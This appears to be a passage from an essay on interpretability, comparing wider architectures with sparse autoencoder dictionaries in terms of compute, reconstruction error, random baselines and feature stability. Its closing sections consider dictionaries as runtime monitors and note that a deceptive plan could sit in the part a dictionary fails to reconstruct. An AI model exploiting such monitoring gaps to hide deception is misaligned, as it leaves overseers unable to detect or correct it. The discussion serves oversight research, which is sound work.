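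The virtual weight between a neuron in an early layer and one in a later layer is usually r·w, the dot product of their read and write directions. Hyper-connections multiply this by a factor c, which depends on how the early layer distributes its output over the copies, how the copies mix on the way, and how the later layer blends them. Every pair of neurons in those two layers shares the same c. Training could set c to zero, which would remove every accidental connection between two layers with no useful connections. Otherwise, the real and accidental connections keep their relative sizes. In this sense, four copies of a 4,096-dimensional stream are much less useful to someone inspecting the model than one stream with 16,384 dimensions.

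Some versions also let c vary from token to token, so the strength of a connection depends on the text and one can't determine it from the weights alone. A good test would be to apply Turner and colleagues' method of removing the least effective virtual weights to two small models that differ only in the number of copies.

### Adding the width afterwards

Another option is to leave the model narrow and train a wide dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. A sparse autoencoder with n directions for a stream of width d has about 2 × n × d weights, half to encode the stream and half to reconstruct it. With 131,072 directions and a width of 4,096, it has 1.07 billion weights, over five times as many as the block in the table.

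Training one still takes little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of this size on Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the model.

Covering a whole model takes far more compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presents more than 400 dictionaries for three Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million directions in total, many of them probably duplicates. Each dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the suite took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the team had to save about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

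The dictionaries can also be large relative to the model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists dictionaries with up to a million directions at four layers of every Gemma 3 model. For the smallest model, a dictionary with a million directions has about 1.3 billion weights, almost five times as many as the model itself. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it has about 11 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published results for some of the largest single dictionaries. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions, but only 12 million became active in a test on 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of inactive directions to 7%, mainly by starting the reading directions equal to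 the writing ones and adding a training loss that puts inactive directions to use.

Larger dictionaries also take more text to train. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size. Compute per token grows about in proportion to n, so a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times the compute to train. Memory also limits dictionary size. In tests by Goodfire, a training step took 44.6 GiB for 524,288 directions and 66.8 GiB for 786,432, which nearly fills an 80 GB GPU. Recomputing some intermediate values instead of storing them halved the memory but took 31% to 39% longer.

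### What a dictionary leaves out

Replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction shows how much the dictionary misses. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the more common "loss recovered" measure.

The two figures differ so much because the common score measures the damage relative to setting the whole stream to zero, which ruins the model. A reply to Bushnaq in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives an example. Suppose the original loss is 2, zeroing the stream raises it to 13, and using the dictionary raises it to 3. The dictionary has then recovered 91% of the loss, but a language model with a loss of 3 is much worse than one with a loss of 2.

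Bushnaq guesses that most dictionaries leave a model performing as if it had been trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of its compute, but found most papers' scores hard to convert into equivalent compute, which is the more informative measure. Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small error in every prediction can be equivalent to a large cut in training. A figure of a tenth therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary explains only a tenth of what GPT-4 does. The loss in performance doesn't affect users, because they get the original model.

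It isn't clear that larger dictionaries will close the gap. Shi and colleagues report a fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

for a dictionary with n directions. This gives 31% for 16,384 directions, 22% for a million and 20% for 16 million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The larger values of n lie beyond the dictionaries in the fit, so the floor is an extrapolation. It also applies to one kind of dictionary, and another method might get below it.

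More directions can make a dictionary less reliable. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 directions on Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the smaller ones with the same number of active directions. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they didn't test this.

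Tracing a circuit usually requires dictionaries at several layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that replacing several layers at once causes interactions that single-layer tests don't predict. Dictionaries at different layers can also use many of their directions to represent the same content, because the residual stream carries information forward.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the model to fit its dictionary. This could reduce the error, but an inspector would then be studying a slightly different model, which is risky unless the developer also deploys the adapted model.

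Even a perfect reconstruction might not match the model's own units. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size for animals, houses and economies. A dictionary of animals makes the first kind of circuit simple, but a circuit that uses size has a thousand small connections. A dictionary of attributes has the reverse problem. Including both doesn't help. The animals alone already add up to the full activation, so the dictionary would have to divide each activation between the two descriptions.

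### Scores that random directions can match

Shi and colleagues base their warning about barely trained dictionaries on experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who required every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Predictions of when a direction would be active, based on a written description of it, were 88% accurate, compared with 90% after normal training. The restricted dictionaries also did about as well as normal ones at editing facts.

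The restriction leaves a lot of room to learn, so this is less damning than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional stream of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these tests, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the difference was larger. Variance explained fell from 85% to 58%, and the score for editing facts from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But a single frozen direction still detected a named concept as well as a single trained one. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will fit a given concept by luck, and training still adjusted when each one was active. Finding a good direction for "sentiment" in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that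 the whole dictionary is right.

Korznikov and colleagues measured this more directly by using artificial data with known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each dictionary 3,200 directions. When some features were much more common than others, the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

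This test is harsh. The typical noise from 20 active features in 100 dimensions is about 0.45, almost three times the earlier estimate for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But the test isn't impossible, since the fourth design found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. The bias towards common features is more worrying for an inspector, who may be looking for something a model does once in a million tokens.

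Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. Dictionaries for models with random weights often got description scores close to those for trained models. But the directions from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Directions are scored on how easy they are to describe, so one that fires on the word "cat" can score well.

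In tests where the right answer is known, dictionaries do pick up some of what a model has learned. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a model trained to play chess, in which a dictionary scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for a dictionary for the same network with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionary still missed much of what the model represents.

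### Do wider dictionaries converge on the same features?

If a model has a definite set of features, dictionaries of different sizes should find many of the same ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary too small for all of them still finds the most common ones. A larger dictionary should then keep those features and add rarer ones.

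They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Chance can't explain this in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The theory could also explain why some features seem to vanish as dictionaries grow. A dictionary with room for only one direction to cover pets, dogs and cats learns a general pet direction. With room for two, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no direction is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately, and the general feature returns. Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words that start with "a". The pattern disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries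 use more directions at once, so the limit on active directions seems to matter as much as the total number.

Mixed directions also separated as the dictionaries grew. In the dictionary with 4,096 directions, one direction was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The dictionary with 131,072 directions had a separate direction for each. The argument that more width separates mixed units holds fairly well for dictionaries, whose training, unlike an ordinary MLP's, penalises using many units at once.

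These results are promising, but the word "atomic" overstates them. The 70% is about 2,900 common directions, and nobody yet knows how many of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary would remain in a larger one. The proven guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, a dictionary must be eight times as large to double the number of features it is guaranteed to find. Dictionaries did much better than this in simulations.

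Dictionaries trained on the same activations could also agree because they find the same patterns in the text, whether or not the model uses those patterns. Repeating the test on a model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for description scores, would help rule this out. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of a language model next.

Agreement also depends on the training method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries on an image model from different random starting points. Average agreement between runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across five methods at the same sparsity, where 1 means full agreement. With a less consistent method, what an inspector finds in one dictionary may depend partly on the random seed.

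### What an inspector gets for the money

Of these options, only a dictionary can be added to a model that already exists. Its designer can retrain it with more directions or different text without affecting the model's users. Most of the work is in training the dictionary and studying the results.

That changes if the dictionary has to monitor the model while it runs. Checking all 131,072 directions at one layer of a 4,096-dimensional stream takes about 1.07 billion operations per token, more than twice what the block uses. Doing this at every layer would add more compute than quadrupling the hidden width of every MLP. A monitor would more likely check only a few layers, or only the directions relevant to a particular risk.

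A dictionary also leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that when Anthropic traced circuits through an 18-layer model using a dictionary of 10 million features, 39% of the influence on the output ran through the part that the dictionary didn't explain. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers felt that their graphs satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

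A changed architecture has no such remainder, because the units being studied are the ones the model computes with. But the developer has to choose it before training, and it adds computation to every token from then on. Working with the model's own units also doesn't make them readable, since an ordinary dense model computes with its own units too, and those are often hard to read.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive a user. If a dictionary's direction for deception is inactive, the plan could still be in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In a model designed to be readable, an inactive neuron for deception contributes nothing. The inspector still has to check whether other neurons do the same job, but can check all of them.
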